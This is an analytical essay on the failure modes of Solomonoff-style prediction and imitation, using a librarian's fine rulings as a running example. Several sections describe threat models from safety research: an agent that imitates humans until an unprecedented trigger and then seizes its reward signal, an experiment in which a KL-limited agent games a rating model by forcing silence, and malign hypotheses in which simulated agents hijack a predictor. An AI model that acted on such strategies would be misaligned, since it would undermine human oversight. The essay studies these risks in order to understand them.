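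A person's policy includes her mistakes. To find out how the librarian would rule if she were never tired or biased, someone has to separate her goals from her planner. Under Christiano's plan, nobody else has to make that separation, because the modelled person has centuries to notice her own mistakes before she states a goal. The plan instead requires correctly predicting what she would think and say over those centuries, but her record contains only rulings on library fines.

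## Situations unlike any in the record

Suppose the library starts to lend telescopes, and a borrower returns one late. The record contains only rulings on books, so it provides no test of how a program treats other items. A switching program can copy any program consistent with the record until the first request about something other than a book, then do something simple from then on, such as waiving every fine. It is longer than the program it copies only by the description of the trigger and the simple act.

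If the addition takes 15 bits, each switching program has 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768, of the weight of the program it copies. The ratio is the same after 40 rulings on books as after 40 million.

This hardly matters when the only options are to waive or charge, because a share of 1/32,768 barely changes the prediction. It matters much more when the decision is a long text. Suppose the librarian answers each request with a letter of about 100 words, and each word has a probability of about 1/8 given the words before it. A faithful program then gives any particular letter a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. A switching program that sends a blank page after the first telescope gives that reply all of its probability, so the mixture gives the blank page a probability of about 1/32,768, or 2⁻¹⁵. The blank page is therefore about 2²⁸⁵ times as probable as any particular letter the librarian might write.

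A reply drawn at random from the predictor will still almost always be a letter in the librarian's manner, because there are so many such letters, but the single most probable reply is the blank page. Searching the possible replies for one that serves another purpose raises the same difficulty.

### An optimiser that has to stay close to the predictor

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about such a search in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The theorem concerns agents that choose actions to maximise a reward. Designers can rarely write a reward that matches exactly what they want, so they often require the agent to stay close to a trusted person's policy. Nobody has that policy as a formula, so the designers use a predictor of it instead. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a language model for reward but penalise it for moving away from the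 original model, which only predicts text.

The usual measure of how close the agent's policy is to the predictor is the relative entropy (KL divergence) between them, summed over all the agent's future actions. If the agent is certain to take an action that has probability 2⁻¹⁵ under the predictor, that action adds 15 bits to the total. Any finite limit on the total rules out actions to which the predictor gives a probability of zero.

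Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let U be the function that scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1, and let v be any expected score below the highest attainable one, where the universal mixture supplies the expectations. The theorem states that some policy has an expected score above v and a relative entropy to the predictor of less than

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·M(history)) + d bits,

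where d is a constant that does not depend on U, on E, on the time, or on how long the agent will run.

The proof pairs every program with a modified version that behaves identically until E has happened, then searches for a policy that scores more than v and follows it. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program's length, so the modified programs together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior weight. After E, they all follow the same policy. The predictor therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it, which keeps the relative entropy below Δ.

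The third term specifies when the search stops. A program can approximate from below the product of a policy's expected score and the history's probability, but not the score alone, so the companion needs a target for the product. Cohen and colleagues call this term harder to understand than the others, but powers of two give a rough bound on it. If the target is the highest power of two below the best attainable product, the policy gets at least half the maximum score. For a history with a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000), specifying the target takes about 29 bits plus a constant, and seven more bits bring the score within 1% of the maximum. The limit therefore depends on the history's length, but only logarithmically.

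Suppose Δ is 100 bits. Averaged over a million actions, that is a ten-thousandth of a bit per action, which would look like a very strict limit. A total limit of 10 bits doesn't exclude the high-scoring policy either. The agent can follow that policy with probability one in ten and otherwise copy the predictor, and its relative entropy is then at most a tenth of Δ.

The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit. That policy becomes a safety problem if near-maximal scores are harmful and the agent is capable enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the reward signal from its operators. Such an agent could imitate people until something unprecedented happened, leaving most of its allowance unused, and then switch to the high-scoring policy. The companions' search may also require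 enormous computation, which the universal prior does not penalise.

An agent close to the predictor can still be far from the librarian, because relative entropy depends on the direction of the comparison. Solomonoff's theorem limits the relative entropy of the librarian's policy to the predictor, and this stays small even if the predictor gives a low probability to something she never does. An agent that copies the predictor exactly will occasionally do that thing, so its relative entropy to the librarian's policy is infinite.

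Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two policies. Limiting it instead of relative entropy makes the problem worse. With a limit of 1%, the agent could do something 1% of the time that the librarian would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the expected score become more likely, even if the predictor is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

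### How little a longer record helps

A longer record does use up triggers. Once the librarian has ruled on a telescope, "the first request that isn't about a book" no longer describes a future event, and the remaining triggers may take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "request number T arrives", which are unprecedented by definition.

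The simplest such T could be extremely far off, but some nearby triggers also have short descriptions. After a million requests, the next power of two is 2²⁰, which takes about 8.5 bits to specify, plus a constant. After a trillion requests, it is 2⁴⁰, which takes about 10.1 bits. A million times as much data lengthens the trigger's description by less than two bits, so the designers can hardly relax the limit on the agent.

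Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a practical counterpart to these artificial triggers, because developers still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

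Mixtral was also the predictor that the agent had to stay close to. The agent could diverge from it by a total of either 10 or 20 nats per episode (about 14 or 29 bits). A fixed penalty per token, the usual method, had not worked. The agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty made no difference, or never started to learn. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the agent's architecture. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had earned too little reward.

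The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5 each time. The agents used most of their allowance in the first few responses. Staying silent after that used little more, because the predictor then predicted more silence. The agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. The 10-nat agents had too small an allowance to guarantee silence, but they used almost all of it to make silence more likely.

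GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the one from the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total allowance halved the allowance per token, but the agents did not behave more normally. They gave empty responses about as often as before with a total allowance of 10 nats, and more often with 20.

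Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents moved further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. An agent that is always silent can stay within 10 nats of the predictor only if the predictor gives silence a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student. Their argument is plausible, but they did not check the training data. Web text contains many broken transcripts and runs of blank lines, so Mixtral may have learned to predict silence partly from examples.

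The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can redirect a predictor of human text towards simple behavior with a small, mostly one-off penalty, but it involved no unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also point out that silence is simple for reasons other than maximising the reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions.

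### Imitation without an optimiser

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the same researchers, later argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation on its own is much less dangerous. They respond to an argument, which they attribute to Krueger, that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a person would. On this argument, an imitator might explain some recorded actions as optimal planning, and then plan optimally in a similar situation, with drastic results. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit the whole record, and that a model that predicts human actions in most contexts and optimal ones in a few special contexts would be "curiously cumbersome".

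This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, because a cumbersome program is longer and Δ measures how much longer. A library that draws its letters at random from the predictor has a 1 in 32,768 chance of the simple act at the first request for a telescope, whereas an optimiser deliberately seeks out that unlikely reply. Even with random draws, the small risks add up. If the library meets 1,000 new kinds of request and each has its own 15-bit switch, the chance that at least one leads to the simple act is about 3%. That risk may be acceptable if the result is a blank letter, but not if it is a disaster.

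### Acting only when the leading programs agree

The predictor could instead ask the librarian whenever the leading programs disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this, adapting an idea from an earlier agent that assumes the worst among the plausible models of the world. For each request, it follows these steps:

1. Rank the candidate policies by posterior weight, counting only the librarian's own rulings as evidence. (The imitator's rulings are interventions.)
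2. Keep a policy in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. For each possible decision, find the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it.
4. Take each decision with that lowest probability, and ask the librarian with whatever probability is left over.

In the earlier example with 40 decisions, rule A had 96.9% of the weight, rule B 3.0%, and the reversal at decision 41 about 0.02%. The top set contains A and B if α is 0.01, and also the reversal if α is 0.0001. Suppose the top set has two members, one giving a waiver a probability of 90% and the other 70%. The imitator then waives the fine 70% of the time, charges it 10% of the time, and asks in the remaining 20% of cases.

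At the first telescope, the imitator cannot send a blank page on its own if any policy in the top set gives the blank page a probability of zero. One faithful policy is therefore enough to prevent it, however many switching programs the set contains.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the librarian's true policy is among the candidates, with a prior weight w. The true policy then stays in the top set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The first main guarantee is that the questions become rare:

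expected sum over all requests of (probability of asking)³ ≤ N·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where N is the number of possible decisions. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, although the questions may never stop. If it fell like 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 requests and 2,000 in the first million.

The second guarantee is that events that would be unlikely with the librarian in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives a decision of its own a higher probability than she would. She may also make the same decision when the imitator asks her, so the decision's overall probability is at most (1 + q) times hers, where q is the probability of asking. These factors multiply over the requests, and the limit on q keeps their product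 from growing too large. The guarantee also requires that the borrowers and the librarian react to a ruling in the same way whoever made it.

Both guarantees are numerically very weak. For a 30-bit policy with two possible decisions and α = w/100, which keeps the true policy in the top set with a probability of at least 99%, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 6 × 10⁴³. By comparison, the mixture makes at most 30 mistakes on such a policy if the librarian keeps ruling. Over 1,000 requests, the second guarantee constrains only events to which the librarian gives a probability below about exp(−4 × 10¹⁶). It is most useful for things she would never do, which the imitator will not do either while the true policy is in the top set.

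In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the imitator does far better than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. About 12,000 of the 32,768 time steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked about 487 questions on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If the candidates have equal prior weight, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But the true policy was among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues accept will be unrealistic in many settings. They also give no general advice on estimating w, which the designers need to choose α.

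### How many questions are necessary

Better proofs could lower the limit, but some cases require many questions. The discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the method, includes an example with N equally weighted hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 requests and 1,000 programs, only one of which is correct. On one unknown request, the 999 wrong programs all recommend the same disastrous ruling. On each of the other requests, a different wrong program objects to the correct ruling and the rest accept it. Every request therefore sets one program against all the others, and the imitator can't tell which side is right, so it has to ask about 1,000 times. A predictor that followed the majority would make at most one mistake, but that mistake would be the disastrous ruling.

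The predictor can ask far fewer questions if harmful programs have little weight. Another participant in the discussion sketched a method for a deterministic person with two options. It assumes that the harmful programs have a total prior weight of at most ε, that the true program has at least δ, and that any prediction from harmless programs alone is safe. The predictor discards programs with a weight below δ. It then acts if all remaining programs predict the same option, or if one option leads by a weight of more than ε, because the harmful programs cannot produce a lead that large. Otherwise it asks the person. At first, each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. Once about ε remains, each answer removes at least one program of weight δ or more. The total is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, or about 1,044 if ε is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 2⁻³⁰.

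The participants disagreed about the ratio ε/δ. One thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Another expected the faithful program to be shorter, because a harmful program has to compute both the correct answer and when to depart from it. The second view is right for switching programs built on the true program. By the Kraft inequality, the descriptions of all possible triggers and acts have a combined weight of at most 1, so these switching programs together weigh no more than the true program. A huge ratio would require much shorter harmful programs that also fit the record.

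### Combining the imitator with an optimiser

Cohen and colleagues proposed in the 2024 paper that a reward-seeking agent be required to stay close to this cautious imitator rather than to the full mixture. While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's probability for each action is never higher than the trusted person's. Any agent within a given relative entropy of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. Staying close to the mixture did not guarantee this. Sometimes no action is within the limit, and the agent has to stop and ask for help.

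Nobody has a practical version of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Other researchers have relaxed the goal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) treats each payoff as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step and multiplies the payoffs to get the overall chance. The goal is an agent whose overall chance approaches that of a possibly imperfect mentor, while the rate at which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

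All these methods need someone who can answer the questions on which the leading programs disagree, as a librarian can in a working library. Christiano's definition of what a person would decide after centuries of reflection concerns situations that the person will never face, so nobody can supply the answers.

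## The choice of programming language

When nobody can correct the predictor, its answer depends on which of the programs consistent with the record are short. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Rules about weekdays are shorter in a language with a built-in calendar than in one without.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change program lengths. Let U and V be universal machines. Because U can imitate V, there is a string t, the translator, such that U produces from t followed by p whatever V produces from p alone. If p is the shortest V program for an object x, then t followed by p is a U program for x. Hence

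K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of t. The same translator works for every program, so c does not depend on x. V likewise has a translator for U, of length c′, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′. The two lengths therefore never differ by more than the longer translator.

A similar bound holds for the universal prior. Putting t in front of a V program that prints x gives a U program that prints x and has 2^(−c) times the weight. M_U(x) is therefore at least 2^(−c) times M_V(x). According to *Law without law* (2017), such bounds motivate the usual practice of picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything with respect to it.

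But a prediction compares the weights of two strings, the record followed by a waiver and the record followed by a charge, so both translators affect the odds. The odds of a waiver under U can differ from those under V by a factor of up to 2^(c + c′).

### A machine that favors a chosen ruling

Suppose the shortest program on U that fits the librarian's record is 300 bits long, so the record carries about 300 bits of information. This program predicts that the librarian will waive the next fine. The shortest program that fits the record but predicts a charge is 340 bits long. If other programs add little weight to either prediction, the predictor on U gives odds of about 2⁴⁰ to 1 in favor of a waiver.

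Now build a machine V that works as follows:

- If the first input bit is 0, V runs the charging program.
- If the first input bit is 1, V runs U on the remaining bits.

V is universal, because after a 1 it can do anything that U can. To imitate V, U needs a translator containing the 340-bit charging program and instructions for the two branches. If the instructions take 160 bits, the translator is 500 bits long.

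| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the waiving program | 300 bits | 301 bits |
| Length of the charging program | 340 bits | 1 bit |
| Resulting odds | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for a waiver | 2³⁰⁰ to 1 for a charge |

Both predictors are practically certain about the next ruling, but they disagree. The theorem allows this because their odds differ by a factor of 2³⁴⁰, and with translators of 500 bits and 1 bit, they could differ by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰¹.

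Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) applies the same construction to a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine gives that string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), and the rigged machine gives it more than one half. Algorithmic information theory provides no obvious way to decide which machine is the better choice.

### Whether more data removes the effect

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short record and any continuation, someone can choose a machine that predicts that continuation. They argue that the choice matters only for short records, because predictions become independent of the machine as the record grows.

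This is true if people choose their machines before they see the record. Suppose the librarian's policy is deterministic and takes 300 bits on U, and V needs a 500-bit translator to imitate U. The policy then takes at most 800 bits on V. Whenever the two predictors guess differently, at least one of them is wrong, and the earlier limit on mistakes allows 300 on U and 800 on V. They can therefore disagree on at most 1,100 requests, however many requests there are. (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that this defence is not available for computable approximations, which do not always converge.)

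A limit of 1,100 disagreements is little help to a library with 40 rulings, or even with 1,000. It also gives no protection against someone who chooses the machine after seeing the record. For example, a machine could run a program unchanged if twenty 1s precede it, but reverse its output at the next request if a single 0 precedes it. The reversed versions then have 2¹⁹ times as much weight as the originals. This works however much information the record contains, because the reversal applies to every program that fits the record.

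Such a machine does limited damage if the librarian keeps ruling. In the example with the table, one waiver eliminates the charging program. Every program that remains on V is then a U program with a 1 in front, so the two predictors agree from that point on. The rigged machine causes only one mistake, though it may still be serious if it concerns the only decision anyone wanted to predict.

For situations unlike any in the record, predictors based on two ordinary languages can disagree indefinitely. Suppose that in one language, a rule applies to every kind of item unless the program makes an exception. In the other, the program must list the kinds of items a rule covers, and the output for everything else is "waive". If the library has only lent books, exempting telescopes from the rule takes 15 extra bits in the first language, and including them takes 15 extra bits in the second.

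For the first late telescope, the first predictor gives odds of 2¹⁵ to 1 in favor of the usual rule, and the second gives the same odds in favor of an automatic waiver. As with the switching programs, more rulings on books would not change these odds.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose giving the predictor background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science. This knowledge can be an earlier part of the sequence, or an extra input when we measure the complexity of each hypothesis. If it includes thousands of rulings on telescopes from other libraries, both predictors can learn from those rulings. But the method is less useful for questions nobody has faced, such as what the librarian would decide after centuries of reflection.

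### Agents that never test a false belief

For pure prediction, changing the programming language changes the limit on mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI, which uses the universal prior to choose actions, has no comparable guarantee, because an agent's prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

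Suppose AIXI runs the fines desk and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each day. Choose any computable policy for it, such as charging every fine, and a small number ε. Leike and Hutter then construct a "dogmatic" prior by combining two hypotheses:

1. The first has weight 1/2. It makes the same predictions as the usual universal mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
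2. The second is the usual universal mixture, with weight ε/2.

If ε is 0.01, the threat of permanent punishment has about 99% of the weight. It keeps that share as long as the agent charges every fine, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, waiving a fine has an expected value below 0.01. The agent will therefore keep charging as long as that policy's value under the usual mixture is above 0.01. It will never discover that the punishment doesn't exist, even if waiving fines would have earned it far more.

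A predictor does not have this problem as long as the librarian keeps ruling. Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If the agent maximizes only its next reward, however, the threat of later punishment does not affect its choices, and it learns to predict well.

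Their other construction is an "indifference" prior. The machine first reads m bits and uses them to flip some of the agent's first m actions. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so every course of action leads to the same mixture of outcomes, and all policies have equal value for an agent that counts only the rewards from those m steps. Every program on this machine is longer than m bits, which Leike and Hutter consider unnatural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

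These results also undermine a measure of intelligence that scores agents by their average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but its score can be close to the minimum if the machines differ. An agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable machine.

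Meulemans and colleagues note that adding good exploration to AIXI reduces the problem. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The dogmatic prior influences a reward-seeking agent through the threat of low reward, so it does not apply directly to a predictor that only imitates the librarian. However, such a predictor also keeps its initial bias after she retires.

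### The search for a natural machine

Müller looked for a way to rank machines without choosing one first. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine rigged to print a million coin tosses can imitate an ordinary machine by reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one.

He imagined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it processes the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, a coin toss decides between them. The walk soon leaves the rigged machine and almost never returns. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares could serve as weights for averaging the universal prior over all machines, which would remove the arbitrary choice of machine.

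Müller proved that no such shares exist. His proof uses a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0, and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The walk therefore stays on the chain forever with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%, so it never settles into fixed proportions.

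For some smaller sets of machines the shares do exist, but someone has to choose the set. Müller also shows that any such set has equally good alternatives, whose machines print the same outputs under different names. The library faces this choice of names when it decides how to store its rulings. It could store a 1 for every waiver, or a 1 for every ruling that matches what the charging program would have done. A computer can convert either version into the other, but in the second version the charging program's output is a run of 1s.

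Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, but his theorems cover only his own method. One could answer him by excluding complicated ways of renaming the outputs, but measuring how complicated they are requires a reference machine.

### Machines that people would actually use

Nobody would choose the rigged machines for an honest purpose, and short programs may be enough to translate between the languages people use, in either direction. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that such short translators exist, but point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine for measuring them.

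Requiring short translators between machines does not exclude every bad machine. The dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs enough bits to describe itself, ε and the enforced policy, up to a constant. That total can be small if the policy is as simple as charging every fine.

For a short record, small differences between ordinary languages can change the prediction. In the example with 40 decisions, rule A was 5 bits shorter than rule B. Suppose A depends on the size of the fine and B on the day of the week. A language with a built-in calendar might shorten B by 8 bits and leave A unchanged. B would then be 3 bits shorter than A, and if the two rules disagreed about the next request, the predictor would give B's ruling a probability of about 89%.

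Another defence, used in *Realism about the external world* (2026) for a theory built on the universal prior, is to count as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine, as is usual in algorithmic information theory. Eventual convergence and bounds with an unspecified constant qualify, but no definite probability for the librarian's next ruling does, because different machines give different probabilities after any finite record.

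### Whether success justifies a preference for simplicity

The predictor's convergence on the truth can look like a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016) sets out the argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*. Predictors based on the universal prior favor continuations that make the whole sequence easier to compress, and they are reliable for every "effective" source, one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to lead to the truth.

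Sterkenburg's objection relies on the result, proved by Wood and colleagues, that universal priors are equivalent to mixtures over effective probability rules. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing the weights in the mixture, and the convergence proof requires only that the true rule has some positive weight. It still holds if half the weight goes to the 340-bit charging program or to any other convoluted rule.

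On this reading, the argument shows only that a predictor built on the assumption of an effective source will predict well if the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that effectiveness, not simplicity, is the central assumption of Solomonoff's theory. He returns to the question in a draft chapter, *Solomonoff induction* (2026), where he also argues that the theory fails two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor.

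A defender could point out that effectiveness is a very mild assumption, which makes the reliability result more impressive but gives no reason to prefer short programs among the effective ones. Restricting the argument to natural machines gives the preference for simplicity more content, but the convergence theorem cannot justify that restriction because it holds equally for rigged machines.

Another reply is that any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favor short ones. At most 1,000 programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so beyond some length every program weighs less than that, and the same holds for any other threshold. But the weights could rise with length up to a million bits and only then fall, so this reply doesn't show whether a 30-bit rule deserves more weight than a 35-bit one.

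A more practical reply is that the limit on errors depends on the weight of the true rule, so a predictor that favors simple rules learns quickly when the true rule is simple. This is a good reason to use such a predictor for a librarian whose policy is probably simple in the chosen language, but the belief that it is simple must come from another source, such as experience with other librarians.

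Sterkenburg recounts that Solomonoff long regarded the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and searched for an objective choice. In his later work, Solomonoff treated the choice as a subjective but unavoidable way to supply prior information. On this view, a language designed for the library might have short words for money, illness and bereavement.

### A human brain as the reference machine

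We could supply much more prior information by using a simulated human brain as the reference machine. The simulated person sits in an empty room with an endless notebook. The input is a set of instructions in English, and the output is whatever the person writes down. If the person never tires and follows instructions reliably, they can carry out any program by hand, so the machine is universal.

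In English, the instruction "waive the fine if the excuse is sad" takes 175 bits, at 5 bits for each of its 35 characters. On an ordinary machine, a program that recognises sad excuses might need thousands of bits. The rule of thumb "waive any fine under two pounds" takes 155 bits in English and matches 90% of the librarian's rulings. Suppose the instruction about sad excuses matches 99%, as the 10,000-bit model of her mind did in the earlier comparison. It then becomes a better explanation than the rule of thumb after about 52 rulings, or roughly one day's work. In the earlier comparison, where the rule of thumb took 30 bits, the mind model became the better explanation only after about 25,700 rulings.

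Some bad explanations also become short. "A witch did it" takes only a few words because the person already knows what a witch is. But a program still has to produce the actual record. If the rulings look like coin tosses, this explanation doesn't determine any of them, so a thousand rulings still take about a thousand extra bits. Over a long record, the brain also can't do much worse than an ordinary language, because the instructions can include an ordinary program for the person to run by hand.

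By Müller's standard this machine is very unnatural, because an ordinary computer would need a description of the whole brain to imitate it. Yet from a short record of a librarian's decisions, it may predict the librarian much better than a simple machine does. How easily a machine can be imitated is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts people.

A brain is shaped by a lifetime of evidence, so using one as the reference machine builds that person's knowledge and prejudices into the prior. Someone who distrusts hospital excuses, for example, may need a longer explanation before accepting a policy that favors such excuses. Nothing in the theory determines whose brain to use. The designers would not need the universal prior if they could specify the librarian's own brain exactly enough to run it, because they could predict her ruling by showing that brain the new request.

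## Programs that contain agents with aims of their own

A program that simulates a universe also simulates whoever lives in it. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that some of these inhabitants could work out that a predictor somewhere relies on the universal prior, and could then try to control its predictions. The program that simulates them would be consistent with the librarian's record as long as they reproduced it correctly, and it might be shorter than any program that simulates the librarian's own universe. Such a program is usually called a malign hypothesis.

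No one in another universe would go to this trouble over a prediction about library fines. But in Christiano's earlier plan, an AI's goal is a prediction of what one person would decide after centuries of reflection, so the prediction could determine the future of a civilisation. Suppose the librarian is that person and the predictor has only the record of her rulings.

### From simple laws to a wrong prediction

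The argument runs as follows:

1. A short program simulates a universe with simple laws for an enormous length of time. The universal prior does not penalise running time.
2. Life evolves there, and agents with preferences gradually come to control most of that universe.
3. The agents discover that their laws are simple. They infer that short programs simulate their universe, and that some of those programs print what happens at a particular place in it.
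4. They simulate other universes, looking for people who base important decisions on the universal prior. In one of them they find the library and its record.
5. They write the record at places that a short program would be likely to read, and follow it with rulings that suit their own purposes.

A program that reads one of those places prints the right rulings until the decision the agents care about, and then prints the ruling they prefer.

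The text of a malign hypothesis specifies only a universe's laws, its starting state and a place to read the output. The record and the switch arise while the program runs, so the hypothesis need not be longer than the program it copies, unlike a switching program, which always is. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares this to an awkward version of Python in which every letter of a command has to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to use the one command that runs a piece of text as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program for a given output can run a different system and inherit that system's faults.

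### The bits on each side

The intended program here is the recorder simulation from the earlier comparison, which simulates the librarian's universe and reads the computer's memory. It had 40,000 bits. The lengths below are again invented:

| | Intended program | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Where and how to read the output | 39,000 | 500 |
| The agents' decision to try, and to use this channel | – | 50 |
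| Their choice of this record as a target | – | 100 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,650 |

The program needs bits to select a case in which the agents choose as required. If one civilisation in 1,000 would make the attempt, selecting one that does takes about 10 bits. If the agents write out 2¹⁰⁰ different records in different places, selecting the place with the librarian's record takes 100 bits.

The agents save bits on the output channel because they can pick a place that is easy to describe. They also save bits by copying only records on which an important decision depends, whereas the intended program's address has to single out one computer from every star, dust cloud and grain of sand. Participants in the debate call this second saving the "anthropic update". Without it, the first saving would matter little, because selecting the right stream from all the data in the universes the agents study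 would take about as many bits as the intended program's address.

The argument about these agents depends on important decisions rarely being based on a predictor of this kind. If the librarian's universe contains only one such predictor, identifying the universe almost identifies the record. If every similar computer ran one and every prediction mattered, the agents would need nearly as many bits to pick out the record as its address contains.

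Let g be the combined prior weight of the malign hypotheses, and f the combined weight that the intended programs give to all the records the agents would target. If the agents divide their effort among those records in proportion to the weight the intended programs give each one, the odds in favor of the agents are g/f for each record. In the table, g is 2^(−1,550) and f is 2^(−39,900), so the odds are 2^(38,350) to 1.

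Christiano guessed that g could be more than one in a million or one in a billion. To estimate the saving, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* supposes that between one in a billion and one in a million universes use a reference machine that suits the agents, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Then f is between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, counting only decisions and not the dust clouds. If g is 10⁻⁹, the odds are between even and 1,000 to 1 in favor of the agents, but if g is 10⁻¹³, they are between 10 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 against.

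The same essay estimates how short the agents' program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. The shortest known program for the game is 6 bytes long in one language and up to 96 in others. The estimate adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the output channel, for a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Eight bytes can describe any pattern in an 8-by-8 square, but the essay does not identify one that leads to intelligent life. The 6-byte figure also assumes that the predictor's language is one in which the Game of Life is very short.

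### A direct search for important records

An intended program could save bits in the same way. Instead of giving an address, it could simulate many universes, search for records that someone feeds into a predictor of this kind before an important decision, and print one of them honestly. It would have no need of agents. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the cautious imitator, pressed this point in a long exchange with Christiano and put rough numbers on it:

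| | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important records | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to depart from the truth | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Direct search for important records** | 30 | 18–100 |

The agents' route adds up to 96 bits, so on these guesses the direct search has 2⁶⁶ times as much weight. But the agents' route could also have more weight than the direct search, since the lowest figures for the agents add up to 47 bits and the highest figure for the direct search is 100.

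Christiano answered that "a record used for an important decision" is a complicated thing to search for. He thought it was very likely simpler for a program to search for some conspicuous pattern that a civilisation had built to be found. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, but noted that the program would still have to interpret the pattern and decide between conflicting ones. He tentatively thought that the two kinds of search differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

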